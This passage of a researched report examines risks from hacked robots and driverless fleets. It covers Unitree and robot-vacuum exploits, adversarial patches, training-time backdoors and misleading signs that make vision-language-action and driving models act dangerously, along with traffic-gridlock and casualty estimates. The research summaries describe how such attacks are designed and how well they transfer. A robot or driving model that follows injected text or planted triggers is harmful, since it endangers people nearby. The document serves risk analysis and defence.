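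To spread as a worm, UniBLEed needed Unitree's cloud to decrypt another key for each new victim, so one change to the cloud blocked it everywhere. Laflamme confirmed that his attack, as published, had stopped working. UniPwn didn't need a server, because the shared key was already public. To stop a UniPwn worm, Unitree would have had to install new firmware on every robot, including robots whose owners never update them and any that the worm had altered to refuse updates.

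### One vacuum's certificate, and hundreds of thousands of others

An attack through the cloud can reach every machine from the one server that commands them all, as at Subaru, so it doesn't need to spread from machine to machine. Among robots, the largest recent examples involve vacuums.

Each connected Shark vacuum holds a digital certificate, a file that identifies it to the company's servers on Amazon's cloud. The servers checked only that a certificate came from a Shark vacuum, not which one, when they should have limited each vacuum to receiving its own commands. Anyone who extracted the certificate from one vacuum could therefore send commands to others in the same server region. Tom's Hardware's *Robot vacuum flaw lets one stolen certificate run root commands* reported that an intruder could gain full control of another vacuum, see through its camera, and read its map of the home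 and its Wi-Fi password.

The researcher who found this calls himself tokay0. He watched one server region for 24 hours and counted 1,517,605 Shark serial numbers. The devices behind 673,816 of them (44%) replied to a probe in a way that suggested they would accept commands. He took control only of vacuums he had bought himself.

The 1.5 million devices are those tokay0 saw on the network, and more than half of them never answered the probe. The figure of 673,816 is an estimate of how many an attacker might have commanded. These numbers do not describe a mass hacking, though they are easy to read that way, and CyberInsider ran a headline about millions of vulnerable vacuums. The worldwide total could have been higher because tokay0 watched only one region, but an attacker would have needed a certificate from each region.

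SharkNinja, the maker, was slow to fix the flaw. tokay0 reported it on 1 March 2026 and published the method in mid-July, after the company missed its own deadline for the fix. He recorded the flaw as fixed on 20 July, 141 days after his report. SharkNinja only had to change permissions on its own servers, and owners didn't have to install anything.

In the other case, earlier that year, software engineer Sammy Azdoufal found a flaw by accident while trying to drive his DJI Romo vacuum with a PlayStation controller. He used an AI coding assistant to work out how the vacuum communicated with DJI's servers, and extracted the token, a digital pass that proved he owned the vacuum. Lichtenberg (2026) reported that the servers accepted the token as proof that he owned nearly 7,000 vacuums in 24 countries. He could have watched live video from strangers' homes.

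Azdoufal didn't exploit this, and shared his findings with the news site The Verge, which told DJI, according to Popular Science's *Man accidentally gains control of 7,000 robot vacuums*. DroneDJ (2026) reported that DJI fixed the flaw within weeks and said no user data appeared to have been misused. The Jeep hack took two experts a year, but Azdoufal's discovery suggests that one curious owner with an AI assistant can now get into a badly designed server.

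| Case | Route | Possible reach | State of the fix |
|---|---|---|---|
| UniPwn, 2025 | Bluetooth | Robots of at least four Unitree models, if nearby | Mostly complete, according to Unitree |
| Congress talk, 2025 | Cloud | Any G1 connected to the internet | Not reported |
| Congress talk, 2025 | Radio remote control | G1s within radio range | Only in the next hardware generation |
| DJI Romo, 2026 | Cloud | Nearly 7,000 vacuums | Fixed within weeks |
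| Shark, 2026 | Cloud | Perhaps 674,000 vacuums in one region | Fixed after 141 days |
| UniBLEed, 2026 | Bluetooth and cloud | G1s nearby, then others near those | Cloud fixed, firmware fix unconfirmed by its finder |

### A database of robot flaws

On 2 December 2026 the Robotic Hacking Community, a group linked to the DEF CON hacker conference, launched a public database of known flaws in robots, drones and the AI software behind them. Of its records, 255 concern robots specifically. Modern Robotics & A.I. gave these counts, based on data up to 16 November:

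- An attacker could exploit 167 of the 255 flaws (65.5%) over a network, with no login and no action by the user.
- For 127 (49.8%), the group found confirmed evidence of a fix. The share for AI software was 90%.
- The group judged that 81 (31.8%) could have serious physical safety effects. This is its own assessment and doesn't rest on actual attacks.

Each record describes one flaw, so the first figure doesn't mean that two-thirds of robots are open to attack. A flaw might affect anything from a single laboratory model to every vacuum from a large manufacturer. Some of the 128 flaws without a confirmed fix may have a fix that nobody has documented.

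The most worrying flaws would be those that are both easy to reach remotely and physically dangerous, but they can't be counted from these totals. Since 167 and 81 add up to less than 255, the overlap between the two groups could be anywhere from zero to 81. Zero is unlikely, because UniPwn and similar flaws give an attacker control of the motors.

The records are also not a random sample of robot flaws. Víctor Mayoral-Vilches, founder of the robot security company Alias Robotics, told IEEE Spectrum that researchers concentrate on Unitree mainly because its robots are affordable and easy to get. An expensive factory robot that outsiders can't buy may have just as many flaws but hardly appear in the database. People are also more likely to look for and publish a dramatic remote takeover than a flaw that requires opening up the robot.

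The group also has a commercial connection. CTFtime lists researchers at the security company VicOne as the organisers of its robot-hacking event, and The Robot Report noted that VicOne sells protection to robot makers. The database is still useful for finding and comparing individual flaws, and it shows that many of the flaws found so far can be exploited remotely.

### How much harm could present robots do?

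A hacked robot can attack someone. *Robots Can Be Hacked in Minutes, Chinese Cybersecurity Experts Warn* (Qiao, 2025) describes a demonstration in which Qu took over a Unitree humanoid. After about a minute, the robot stopped responding to its own controller, then rushed at the reporter, swinging its fist. The method bypasses the official controls and drives the motors directly, so limits built into those controls may offer no protection. Laflamme wrote that someone who hacked a G1 could also disable its collision detection.

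Robots have hurt people without any reported hacking. Xu told Qiao that an out-of-control robot had injured someone's foot at his company, and that a robot dog had slammed into children at the World Robot Conference in Beijing in August 2025.

But a G1 is a much weaker weapon than a car. It is about four feet tall, weighs about 90 pounds and moves at up to about 2 metres per second. At that speed it has about 80 joules of kinetic energy, while a two-tonne car at 30 mph has about 180,000. A G1 could seriously injure a child, or an adult it fell on, but most adults could get away from it or push it over. It runs for about two hours on a charge, and most doors and staircases would seriously hinder it.

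Where the robots are used also limits the harm. Typical buyers of the G1 are universities, robotics clubs and start-ups, according to OODA Loop's *This Humanoid Robot Is Cheaper Than Rivals*. Qiao reported that about 80% of Unitree's four-legged robots went to research, education and consumer use in 2024. Many of these robots are switched off most of the time, and people near them in a laboratory usually know how to stop them.

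As a rough estimate with invented numbers, suppose an attacker commands 10,000 humanoids at once, a tenth of them are switched on with a person in reach, and one in 50 of those seriously injures somebody before people escape or cut the power. The resulting 20 serious injuries would be terrible and would probably end the company, but they are far below the scale of a catastrophe.

Robot vacuums are far more numerous but can do little physical harm beyond tripping someone. The greater danger is that an intruder will watch people at home or use a Wi-Fi password stolen from the vacuum to reach their computers. Spying may also be the most attractive use of a hacked humanoid, because the robot has cameras and microphones and the hack can go undetected in an office for months.

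The estimate of 20 injuries depends on limits that are weakening:

- Numbers: Unitree listed its shares in Shanghai in August 2026, and Xinhua described an industry moving quickly from demonstrations to real-world use.
- Strength: the upgraded G1+ of September 2026 has more powerful motors that run cooler, according to Jin (2026), in *Человекоподобный робот, который умеет драться, стал ещё лучше. Представлен Unitree G1+*. Lumos Robotics, another Chinese company, has shown a humanoid that can lift 50 kg, FintecDaily reported.
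- Battery life: the Walker S2, a humanoid from the Chinese maker UBTECH, can change its own battery in three minutes and so work round the clock, FintecDaily also reported.
- Location: companies increasingly include robots in their staffing plans, according to the security firm Recorded Future (2026), and police in Nottinghamshire, England, have begun testing a Go2.

The effects of these changes multiply. If there were a million humanoids instead of 10,000, and half of them were near people instead of a tenth, the same attack would cause 10,000 serious injuries, even if each robot were no stronger than today's. This assumes that one intruder could command all of them, which would require one maker to have a very large share of the market or several makers to have the same server flaw.

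Some robots already in military and security use have comparable flaws. Spain's cybersecurity agency has published three such flaws in the Vision 60, a rugged four-legged robot from Ghost Robotics that armed forces use. Anyone connected to the robot's internal Wi-Fi could steer it without a login, and an intruder on the local network could prevent the real operator from taking back control. The agency listed no fix, Modern Robotics & A.I. reported. An attacker would have to get onto each robot's own network, so the flaws endanger people around one robot more than they help someone seize a fleet.

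Owners can reduce the risk without waiting for the manufacturer. Mayoral-Vilches advised Unitree's customers to turn off Bluetooth and put their robots on an isolated Wi-Fi network. Recorded Future recommends that companies plan how to keep working if they have to take a whole fleet offline. Such plans matter more as companies come to depend on robots, because a manager who can't run the warehouse without them may hesitate to switch them off on mere suspicion of hacking.

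A physical switch that cuts power to the motors would work no matter what the software did, as long as the software couldn't override it. But someone has to reach the switch, which is easier in a staffed laboratory than in a family's kitchen beside a 90-pound machine swinging its arms.

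## One misleading input that works on every copy of a model

An attacker can also misdirect a driverless car or robot without breaking into any computer, by changing what its cameras capture. A trick that works on one machine will probably work on others running the same software in similar conditions, because every copy of the model has the same weights (the numbers learned during training).

Researchers have studied three ways to do this:

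- An adversarial input is a pattern that someone has designed to make a model give a wrong output. To a person it may look like coloured noise. Researchers call a printed one a patch.
- A backdoor is a response that someone plants in a model during training. The model works normally until a particular signal, the trigger, appears.
- Instruction injection uses text in the scene that a language-capable model treats as a command. The text could be on a sign, a poster or another object, as UC Santa Cruz's *Misleading text can hijack AI enabled robots* (2026) explains.

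Many of the recent experiments use vision-language-action models, which turn camera images and a written instruction into robot movements.

### A patch that works on related models

In *When Robots Obey the Patch*, Lu, Yu and colleagues (2025) designed a patch using OpenVLA-7B, a robot model that anyone can download, and tried it on other models. The patch covered about 5% of the camera image and didn't hide the objects the robot had to handle. In simulation, a model built from OpenVLA completed 98% of its tasks normally but only 6% with the patch in view. Four other models built from OpenVLA, each trained for a different group of tasks, averaged 97% without the patch and 44% with it.

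The patch had little effect on π0, a robot model with a different design and different training data, which fell from 92% to 86%.

There is less evidence from real robots. Lu and colleagues ran three tasks three times each with a patch in view, and the robot failed every time, but nine runs are too few to estimate a reliable failure rate. They also noted that smoothed movements and mechanical slack can partly make up for a real robot's bad decisions.

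*VLA-Hijack* (2026) describes a stronger patch, also designed on a version of OpenVLA. In simulation, the patch raised the average failure rate of 11 other models from about 13% to 62%. The three other versions of OpenVLA failed almost every task. Four versions of CronusVLA failed only 12% to 28% of tasks, up from 4% to 14% without the patch.

Neither of these teams reported a defence that stopped its patch, but a later defence did well against several such attacks. Wang, Li and Xu (2026), in *Defending Vision-Language-Action Models against Transferable Attacks via Visual-Proprioceptive Consistency*, used the sensors in a robot arm's joints, whose readings a patch can't falsify. Their software calculates where the arm should appear in the camera image and compares this with where the model's visual processing places it. If the two disagree, the software masks the suspicious part of the image.

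The researchers tested the defence on a real robot arm that had to put a toy duck in a bowl. The arm succeeded in 19 of 20 attempts without a patch, 5 of 20 with a patch in view, and 16 of 20 with both the patch and the defence. Patches redesigned to escape detection lost most of their effect. The defence doesn't cover patches that make a model misjudge some other object rather than the robot's own arm. A driverless car would need a different check, because its cameras mostly look outwards.

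### A backdoor that survives further training

Robot makers can download a base model and fine-tune it (train it further on their own data). Fine-tuning used to remove most backdoors. In *Inject Once Survive Later*, Zhou, Wei and colleagues (2026) planted a backdoor in the parts of a model that fine-tuning barely changes, and used an everyday object, such as a blue mug, as the trigger.

After fine-tuning on clean data, the OpenVLA model completed 95% of its simulated tasks when the trigger was out of view, but only about 3% when it was in view. For π0.5, a newer model in the π0 family, success fell from about 91% to 8%.

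On a real arm, the success rate fell from 28% to 5%. Even a model without the backdoor succeeded only 29% of the time, so this result supports the simulations but is much weaker evidence.

Zhou and colleagues tried three defences: compressing the camera images, adding noise to them, and resetting up to a fifth of the model's components. By the study's own measure, the attack still succeeded at least 87% of the time.

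The simplest use of a backdoor is to make a robot fail. *AttackVLA* (2025) tests a backdoor, in simulation and on physical robots, that makes a robot carry out a whole sequence of actions chosen by the attacker. *TMT* (2026), which presents a method for detecting backdoors while a robot is working, illustrates three more in simulation. One makes the robot move away from its task, another makes it pick up a "toxic box" instead of the groceries it was told to pack, and a third makes it open its gripper at the wrong moment.

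Researchers have planted backdoors in driving models too. *Multimodal Backdoor Attack on VLMs for Autonomous Driving* (2026) describes one triggered by graffiti and mixed-language text. It worked 90% of the time on average, even when only 2.5% of the training data was poisoned. An outsider would struggle to supply that much of a robotaxi company's data by staging scenes in the street, so an insider or a data supplier is the more likely culprit. A car's signature check wouldn't catch the backdoor.

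### Signs that a model obeys

In *CHAI* (2025), Burbano, Ortiz and colleagues looked for signs that would make a language-capable model choose a dangerous action. They tested OpenAI's 2024 model GPT-4o and the open model InternVL with DriveLM, a research system that answers questions about a street scene and then picks an action. With GPT-4o, DriveLM picked the attacker's chosen action in 82% of scenes that the team hadn't used to design the signs, compared with 2% without a sign. With InternVL, the signs raised the rate from 33% to 51%.

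The team also printed signs and tested them on a small robot car with another vehicle directly in front of it, so the correct command was to stop. GPT-4o's command was to proceed 88% of the time with a sign on the other vehicle, about 93% with a sign beside it, and 4% with no sign. The corresponding rates for InternVL were 54%, 42% and 17%. One of GPT-4o's answers included a warning that moving forward could cause a collision, but the command was still to proceed because the sign suggested this was safe.

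GPT-4o is now an old model, and newer ones may resist such signs better. But a model that is better at recognising text isn't necessarily more resistant. Burbano and colleagues think the signs worked better on GPT-4o than on InternVL because GPT-4o recognises text better.

A sign has to work from more than one angle to affect a fleet. In a drone-landing test, signs designed for single images worked 84% of the time on those images but 48% on new ones. A sign designed for many images worked 73% of the time on those images and 71% on new ones.

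| | Patch | Backdoor | Signs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Study | Lu and colleagues | Zhou and colleagues | Burbano and colleagues |
| Models | OpenVLA and descendants, π0 | OpenVLA, π0.5 and another | GPT-4o, InternVL |
| Simulation or test images | Task success fell from 98% to 6% on the worst-affected model | Task success fell from 95% to 3% on OpenVLA | Wrong action in 82% of new scenes with GPT-4o |
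| Real hardware | All nine runs failed | Task success fell from 28% to 5% | Wrong command 88% to 93% of the time with GPT-4o |
| Defence tested | None | Three, with little effect | None |

Burbano and colleagues suggest filtering text out of images or training models to disregard it. But a car can't ignore all text, because it has to obey a sign that says "Road Closed". In *If you're waiting for a sign... that might not be it!* (2026), an unprotected model turned right because of an advertisement and, in another scene, drove on despite a road-closure sign. The proposed defence compares the text with the rest of the scene. In one test, a drone rejected a misleading landing sign because there were people on the roof.

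Waymo's cars drove past ramp-closure signs in April 2026 without any attacker, so a filter that made them more likely to reject signs as false could worsen that problem.

### From the laboratory to a whole fleet

None of these three experiments used a commercial vehicle, and attacks that work in a laboratory often fail on real cars. In *Revisiting Physical-World Adversarial Attack on Traffic Sign Recognition*, Wang, Xie and colleagues (2024) tried published sticker attacks on four popular car models. The stickers were meant to make a car overlook a stop sign or a speed limit sign. They had no effect in 28 of 30 combinations of car, sign and attack. The overall success rate was about 7%, compared with an average of 52% in the original papers.

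One likely reason is that these cars keep a detected sign in memory until they have passed it. A sticker that hides a sign has to prevent every detection, since a single correct reading puts the sign in memory. The same memory helps an attacker who uses a false sign, because the car only has to detect it once.

The two combinations that worked did so every time. A 7% average over different cars is therefore a poor estimate of the risk to a uniform fleet, where every car has the same system and an attacker needs only one method that works on it.

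Even a perfect patch affects only the machines that encounter it. Suppose 100 robotaxis a day pass a billboard with a patch that misleads 80% of them. The first crash might block the road, and the company could route its other cars elsewhere that afternoon, as it can when a street floods. The harm would resemble that near Burlingame in November 2026, when three Waymos drove into the same construction closure. This supports the first step of the containment argument, that one machine can harm only what it can reach.

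A patch could do more harm if it appeared in many places at once. *Understanding Adversarial Transferability in Vision-Language Models for Autonomous Driving* (Fernandez, MohajerAnsari and colleagues, 2026) considers an attacker who takes over digital advertising displays. Someone with access to the display network could put the same image on hundreds of displays in the same minute. A false entry in a shared map could also reach every car at once, as could a false road-closure notice if the company fed such notices to a language-capable model. These routes are plausible, but none of the experiments described here tested them on a fleet.

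An attacker who plants a backdoor has to choose between a common trigger and a rare one. *Natural Reflection Backdoor Attack on Vision Language Model for Autonomous Driving* (2025) describes a backdoor that makes the model's answers much longer when there is a reflection in the camera image. The longer answers could delay a driving decision, and reflections can occur anywhere. If a car met the trigger once in 1,000 hours of driving, a fleet of 4,000 cars that each drive ten hours a day would meet it about 40 times a day. But in a staged release, the first 40 cars together would meet it about once every two and a half days, which would give engineers a good chance of noticing the problem before most of the fleet had the software.

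A rare trigger is easier to hide but affects few cars. The most dangerous trigger would be absent during testing and then appear everywhere. It could be a date, a broadcast message or an image that the attacker puts on advertising screens months later.

### When several makers build on one model

If several companies fine-tune the same foundation model, the same cause could make more than one company's fleet fail. An attacker could use the public version to design a patch without seeing a company's private data or finished model. Wang, Li and Xu consider this the main danger of patches that transfer between models. The backdoor experiment suggests a more direct attack, in which someone poisons the base model. This could affect every company that builds on it, including those whose own training data is clean.

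The evidence that one input can mislead several models is strongest for closely related models. Lu and colleagues' patch did far more damage to models derived from OpenVLA than to π0. Fine-tuning by different makers may also give some protection, since the patch did less damage to the four derived models trained for separate tasks than to the worst-affected one.

An input that misleads one driving model may also mislead models with different designs. Fernandez and colleagues tested three research models in a driving simulator, placing patches on a bus shelter beside a crosswalk and on a highway billboard to make a car keep going towards a pedestrian or steer towards a barrier. A patch designed for one model was 73% to 91% as effective on another model as on its original target.

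Patches transferred better between models with similar vision encoders, the part that turns an image into numbers for the rest of the model. But the model with a different encoder was nearly as vulnerable to other models' patches as the most vulnerable model, scoring 0.81 compared with 0.82. All three models drove with a single camera, so these results may not apply to robotaxis with laser scanners and radar.

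Carmakers can already build on a shared driving model because NVIDIA has publicly released its Alpamayo models, which produce a written explanation and a path for the car. In *ReasonBreak*, Teymoorianfard, Petit and colleagues (2026) made small changes to the text these models receive, such as odd capitalisation, scrambled words and wrong characters. The changes altered the car's path in up to 72% of simulated drives and increased collisions. A faulty speech-to-text system could introduce similar errors without an attacker, in cars from every maker that gave the model transcribed speech.

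Outsiders can't download Waymo's foundation model, so an attacker would have to practise on a different one. Robot makers that start from public models don't have this protection.

### Sensors, fixed rules and different models

The patches and signs above target cameras, but most robotaxis also have laser scanners or radar. These measure distance directly, so a patch on a bus shelter can't make them miss a pedestrian on a crosswalk. Extra cameras help too. *Technical Report on the CVPR 2026@AdvML Workshop Challenge* (2026), which covers a contest to mislead driving models that use six cameras, notes that changing one part of a scene may leave enough correct information elsewhere. But text in the images still worked well as an attack. Lasers and radar offer little protection against it because they can't distinguish a genuine road-closure sign from a printed fake.

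Extra sensors help only if the car acts on their measurements. If a single trained policy combines all the measurements, it may still give too much weight to a misleading image. A separate rule-based check avoids this by limiting what the policy can do. In Burbano and colleagues' test, a simple distance sensor and a rule against driving into a nearby obstacle should have stopped the robot car whatever text was on the sign. Teymoorianfard and colleagues found that even simple rule-based filtering of the text substantially reduced the errors in the Alpamayo models.

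Fixed rules are good at preventing collisions but much worse at catching actions that don't make sense. If a car follows a false sign into an empty side street, a collision rule won't intervene because nothing is in the way. An attacker can also make the car stop by showing it an image that triggers the rule. Showing that image on many screens at once could stop many cars, even if the attempt to hijack them fails.

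The other defense is deliberate diversity, where an operator runs two unrelated models in each car and the car slows down when they disagree. The π0 result suggests that this could catch many patches. But in the driving results, patches made for one model still misled another in 65% to 79% of the video frames during the critical seconds, so both models might often make the same mistake. Models with different training data and vision encoders would probably work better than two versions of one public model, but the company would have to develop and test both, and ordinary disagreements would slow cars down even without an attack.

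## What a simultaneous shutdown or hijacking could do to a city

Nobody has yet used a patch, sign or backdoor to stop a fleet, and the mass stoppages in San Francisco and Wuhan involved too few cars to show what a much larger failure would do. Researchers therefore have to rely on models, the most detailed of which is of Manhattan. *Cyber-physical risks of hacked Internet-connected vehicles* (Vivek, Yanni and colleagues, 2019) calculates how many cars would have to stop at the same moment to break the borough's streets into disconnected pieces. The paper is about hacking but doesn't consider how hackers would stop the cars, so its results apply equally to a faulty update or a server failure.

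### How scattered cars close a street

Percolation theory studies when scattered pieces join into a continuous path, such as pores that let water seep through rock. In *Collective behavior and emergent risks*, Vivek, Yanni and colleagues (2017) applied it to a single road. Other cars can get around one stopped car, but stopped cars block the road completely if they happen to line up across every lane.

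In the 2019 study, the researchers simulated a three-lane road that looped back on itself, so the number of cars stayed constant. Each simulated driver kept a safe distance and changed lanes when that helped traffic flow. After 100 seconds, the researchers stopped some cars at random and watched the rest try to get past. They repeated this with traffic ranging from very light to bumper to bumper.

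Traffic either slowed to about 400 cars an hour in each lane or stopped completely, with almost nothing in between. The outcome depended on the number of stopped cars per kilometre, and hardly at all on the number of other cars on the road. Where traffic stopped completely, it did so as soon as the cars stopped, whereas an ordinary jam builds up as more cars arrive.

The researchers could therefore replace the simulation with a formula. Take two stopped cars in neighbouring lanes, each at a random point on a road of length L. A third car can't pass between them if they are less than s apart, where s is 14 metres, or two car lengths with a little room to spare. The chance of that is

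q = (s/L)(2 − s/L)

On a road with k lanes, a complete barrier needs one car in each lane and k − 1 neighbouring pairs that are all too close, which has probability q^(k−1). If each lane has n stopped cars, there are n^k ways to pick one from each. The chance that at least one of these combinations blocks the road is roughly

P = 1 − [1 − q^(k−1)]^(n^k)

For a two-lane road one kilometre long with six stopped cars in each lane, q is about 0.028 and there are 36 combinations, so P is about 64%. Doubling the number of stopped cars quadruples the number of combinations, which is why roads close so suddenly as the density rises. Extra lanes help a great deal:

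| Stopped cars per km of lane | Two lanes blocked | Three lanes blocked | Four lanes blocked |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 22% | 2% | under 1% |
| 6 | 64% | 15% | 3% |
| 13 | 99% | 82% | 46% |
| 20 | almost certain | almost certain | 97% |

The formula also matched government recordings of real drivers on a Los Angeles freeway when the researchers treated randomly chosen cars as stopped.

### From blocked streets to a broken network

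The researchers then marked each street on a digital map of Manhattan as open or blocked at random, using the formula's probability for its length and number of lanes. They checked which junctions a car could still drive between.

With fewer than about 10 stopped cars per kilometre of lane, a few small areas were cut off, but nearly every junction still had access to a hospital and a fire station. At about 13 per kilometre, the street network split into disconnected pieces, the largest only about as big as the second largest, and access to emergency services fell sharply. Above 20, almost every street was blocked.

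The number 13 fits a classic result in percolation theory, that a very large square grid breaks up once half of its links have closed. By the formula, 13 stopped cars per kilometre of lane would block about 40% of 100-metre two-lane streets and about 70% of 250-metre ones. In a city with blocks of both lengths, about half the links would then be closed.

Georgia Tech's *Hackers Could Use Connected Cars to Gridlock Whole Cities* (2019) reports that stalling 20% of cars at rush hour would freeze traffic in Manhattan, leaving people able to inch around a few blocks at most. Stalling 10% at rush hour, or 20% in the middle of the day, would keep emergency vehicles from getting through quickly.

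### How many cars that means

The study doesn't give the total number of cars on Manhattan's streets, but it can be roughly estimated. If 13 stopped cars per kilometre of lane are 20% of rush-hour traffic, there are about 65 cars per kilometre. Manhattan has perhaps 2,000 kilometres of traffic lanes, a guess based on about 800 kilometres of streets with two or three lanes each. That would mean about 130,000 cars on the road at rush hour. Freezing the city would then take about 26,000 stopped cars, and obstructing emergency vehicles about 13,000. Both numbers are proportional to the true length of the lanes.

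| Group of cars | Number | Per km of lane, if all stopped in Manhattan |
|---|---|---|
| Enough to freeze the city | 26,000 | 13 |
| Waymo's reported goal for the end of 2027 | 20,000 | 10 |
| Enough to obstruct emergency vehicles | 13,000 | 6.5 |
| One large carmaker's share of rush-hour traffic | 13,000 | 6.5 |
| The same carmaker, if 40% of its cars are connected | 5,200 | 2.6 |
| Waymo's whole fleet, November 2026 | 4,488 | 2.2 |
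| Waymo's San Francisco fleet, September 2026 | 1,200 | 0.6 |

So no robotaxi company could bring Manhattan traffic to a standstill today, even if it moved its whole fleet there. Waymo would need about six times as many cars as it has now. Pony.ai expects to have more than 3,000 robotaxis across more than 20 cities by the end of 2026, according to Global Times' *Chinese driverless technology firm to deploy over 2,000 Robotaxis in Europe* (2026).

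Private cars come closer. Vivek and colleagues found that Honda, Toyota, Ford and General Motors each made about 10% of the vehicles registered in New York State. They estimated that if all of one maker's cars stopped at rush hour, the chance of city-wide disruption would be above 40%, and with two makers above 95%. But this requires every car from that maker to be connected and to have the same flaw. In 2020, almost 40% of American vehicles could connect to the internet. The share has probably risen since, because the largest carmakers planned to connect all their new models. However, the commands that outsiders have sent through carmakers' servers would mostly strand parked cars, which don't block traffic lanes.

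In the model, the effect depends on the density of stopped cars, so far fewer are needed to have the same effect in a small area. A district with 50 kilometres of lanes would reach 13 per kilometre with 650 stopped cars, about half of Waymo's San Francisco fleet. In one of the Manhattan simulations, 2,500 stopped cars left more than 95% of the borough's streets open but happened to block over 70% of those in a single neighbourhood. Robotaxis gather where the customers are, so local blockages like this are more likely than in the model, which places stopped cars at random.

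### What the model leaves out

In the model, nobody moves a stopped car. Real drivers would push cars aside, reverse out of a blocked street or mount the kerb, and police would clear the most important roads first. An ordinary car with a dead engine can usually roll, but a driverless taxi may be harder to move because it has no one on board and may keep its brakes on until someone from the company releases them.

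Other omissions probably make the estimate understate the danger. The researchers treated each street as either open or blocked, and left out panic, traffic spilling from blocked streets into open ones, and people leaving their cars and walking in the road. Peter Yunker, who co-led the study, told Georgia Tech that including such effects would probably reduce the number of cars needed significantly. He also told Smart Cities Dive that the street networks of Boston, Atlanta or Los Angeles might break up more easily, because Manhattan's grid offers many ways round a blockage.

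The study also ignores cars that stop inside junctions, on the grounds that including them changes the result for only about one junction in the whole city. That check isn't convincing, because it uses a kilometre-long road with 15 stopped cars per lane. Under the study's formula, such a road is already 99.8% likely to be blocked, so another 20 metres of junction can hardly raise the probability. For a 100-metre block, the same calculation adds about six percentage points, which would mean hundreds of extra blockages in a city with around 10,000 junctions.

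### Jams that grow after the cars have stopped

Vivek, Yanni and colleagues returned to the missing spillover in 2020. *Cascading dynamic slowdowns around hacked vehicles* simulated grids of one-lane roads where traffic kept arriving after some cars had stopped. Queues spread from blocked roads to neighbouring ones. Given enough time, even a low fraction of hacked cars caused serious gridlock, so the 20% figure is better read as an upper limit on the share needed.

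*Quantifying Urban Road Network Vulnerability and Resilience to Attacks* (Vivek, 2020) calculates how fast gridlock spreads from blocked roads. Its simplest model is a grid of 80 short roads, each with room for 25 cars. Blocking one road affects about 6% of trips. Drivers on those trips join a queue, and every 25 of them fill another road, which blocks more trips and makes the queue grow faster. If 40 roads are blocked at the start, about 90% of trips are affected before any queue forms.

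Vivek then applied the method to Boston, using phone records of trips made in the morning rush hour. Stopped cars filled half of the city's road space within two to four hours, depending on how many junctions closed at the start.

That is close to a worst case. Vivek assumed the closures hit the busiest junctions, which a random shutdown wouldn't do. The simulated drivers also kept setting out at the rush-hour rate for hours, always took the normally fastest route and never turned back, whereas real drivers would hear the news and stay at home. Still, the result suggests that the first hour or two matter most. By the earlier estimate, ten recovery crews would need five hours to clear 100 stranded cars, and by then the simulated Boston would be more than half full.

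Such delays can kill people even if no car hits anyone. Emergency response times in New York rose between July 2014 and July 2024. More than half of the increase came from slower travel by emergency vehicles, mainly because of congestion, according to *Facilitating Emergency Vehicle Passage in Congested Urban Areas* (2025). None of the traffic studies estimates how many people would die if a shutdown blocked a city's streets.

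### Dividing cars among separate networks

Vivek and colleagues propose dividing a city's connected cars among separate networks. With 20 networks, each serving 5% of the connected cars, an intruder who got into one would have less than a 10% chance of splitting the city into parts cut off from each other. To do more damage, an attacker would have to break into several networks at once.

To separate its groups of cars, a robotaxi company would have to give each group its own servers, keys and staff accounts as well as its own mobile connection. Otherwise, an intruder with a master password could get into all 20 groups. This separation costs money, and it would not contain a fault in the driving software if every group ran the same release.

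How the company draws the groups matters too. Suppose it has 20,000 cars, with 1,000 in each of 20 cities. If each city is its own group, one break-in stops all 1,000 cars in that city, which could close a district. If the company instead spreads each group evenly across the cities, one break-in still stops 1,000 cars, but only 50 in each city, which is a nuisance. Vivek made a similar suggestion to Georgia Tech, that cars next to each other shouldn't be hackable at the same time.

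### Estimates of deaths from a mass hijacking

A hijacker might try to make cars crash instead of stopping them. The best-known estimate of the toll is about 3,000 deaths, from Consumer Watchdog's *Kill Switch*, a 2019 report by an American campaign group that wanted every car to have a switch for cutting its internet connection. The group worked with car industry engineers, whom it didn't name. The estimate has these steps:

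1. At the busiest time of day, about 7% of American vehicles are on the road.
2. An attacker has secretly infected 80% of the vulnerable ones.
3. Of the infected vehicles on the road, 80% crash.
4. One person dies for every 200 crashes, as in ordinary traffic.

Multiplying these gives about one death for every 4,500 vulnerable vehicles. The group then raised the rate to one in 1,000, because an attacker would try to make the crashes worse and the emergency services might be overwhelmed. A large carmaker sells about three million cars a year in the United States, so at that rate an attack on a single model year would kill about 3,000 people.

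Without that last adjustment, the estimate is about 670 deaths, so more than three-quarters of the total comes from an assumption with no data behind it. The two figures of 80% are also assumptions. The second looks high for cars with a person at the wheel, who can often steer to the side of the road. In the Jeep hack, the researchers could disable the brakes remotely only at low speed. The estimate could also be too low, because it covers only one model year, and the group points out that several years' models often share the same design.

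The total also covers the whole country. A metropolitan area with a twentieth of the cars would have about 34 to 150 deaths.

### A range for different fleets

The same approach can give a range of deaths for other fleets using only three numbers: how many moving vehicles the intruder controls, what share of them cause an injury before someone shuts them down, and how many people die per injury crash.

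Ordinary traffic gives a starting point for estimating deaths per crash. NHTSA counts about 1.7 million crashes a year in the United States that injure or kill someone, and about 40,000 deaths, or roughly one death for every 40 of these crashes. The rate would probably be lower in slow city traffic.

Deliberate attacks can be much worse. In Nice in 2016 a man driving a heavy truck killed 86 people, and in New Orleans on 1 January 2025 a man driving a pickup killed 14. But these were among the deadliest attacks of their kind, and each driver had only one vehicle to control. A single hijacked vehicle could therefore kill many people, but these attacks are a poor guide to the average number of deaths per vehicle if thousands were hijacked.

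The table's three cases all assume that half of the robotaxis and 7% of the private cars are moving. In the low case, 1% of moving cars cause an injury crash, and one person dies per 100 such crashes. In the middle case, 10% cause an injury crash, and one person dies per 40 such crashes. In the high case, 50% cause an injury crash, and one person dies per ten such crashes. The last column assumes that one injury crash in ten leaves a survivor with serious injuries.

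| Vehicles hijacked | Moving | Deaths, low | Deaths, middle | Deaths, high | Dead or seriously injured, middle |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waymo's San Francisco fleet | 600 | under 1 | 1 or 2 | 30 | 8 |
| Waymo's whole fleet | 2,200 | under 1 | 6 | 110 | 28 |
| A fleet of 20,000 robotaxis | 10,000 | 1 | 25 | 500 | 125 |
| Three million private cars | 210,000 | 21 | 525 | 10,500 | 2,600 |

These estimates come from multiplying guesses together, so only their order of magnitude is meaningful. Consumer Watchdog's figures of 670 and 3,000 lie between the middle and high cases for private cars.

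The differences between rows come mainly from the number of cars. Within a row, the high case is 500 times the low one, because the share of cars that crash varies by a factor of 50 and deaths per crash vary by a factor of 10. The share that crash also has the least evidence behind it, because nobody has hijacked a fleet.

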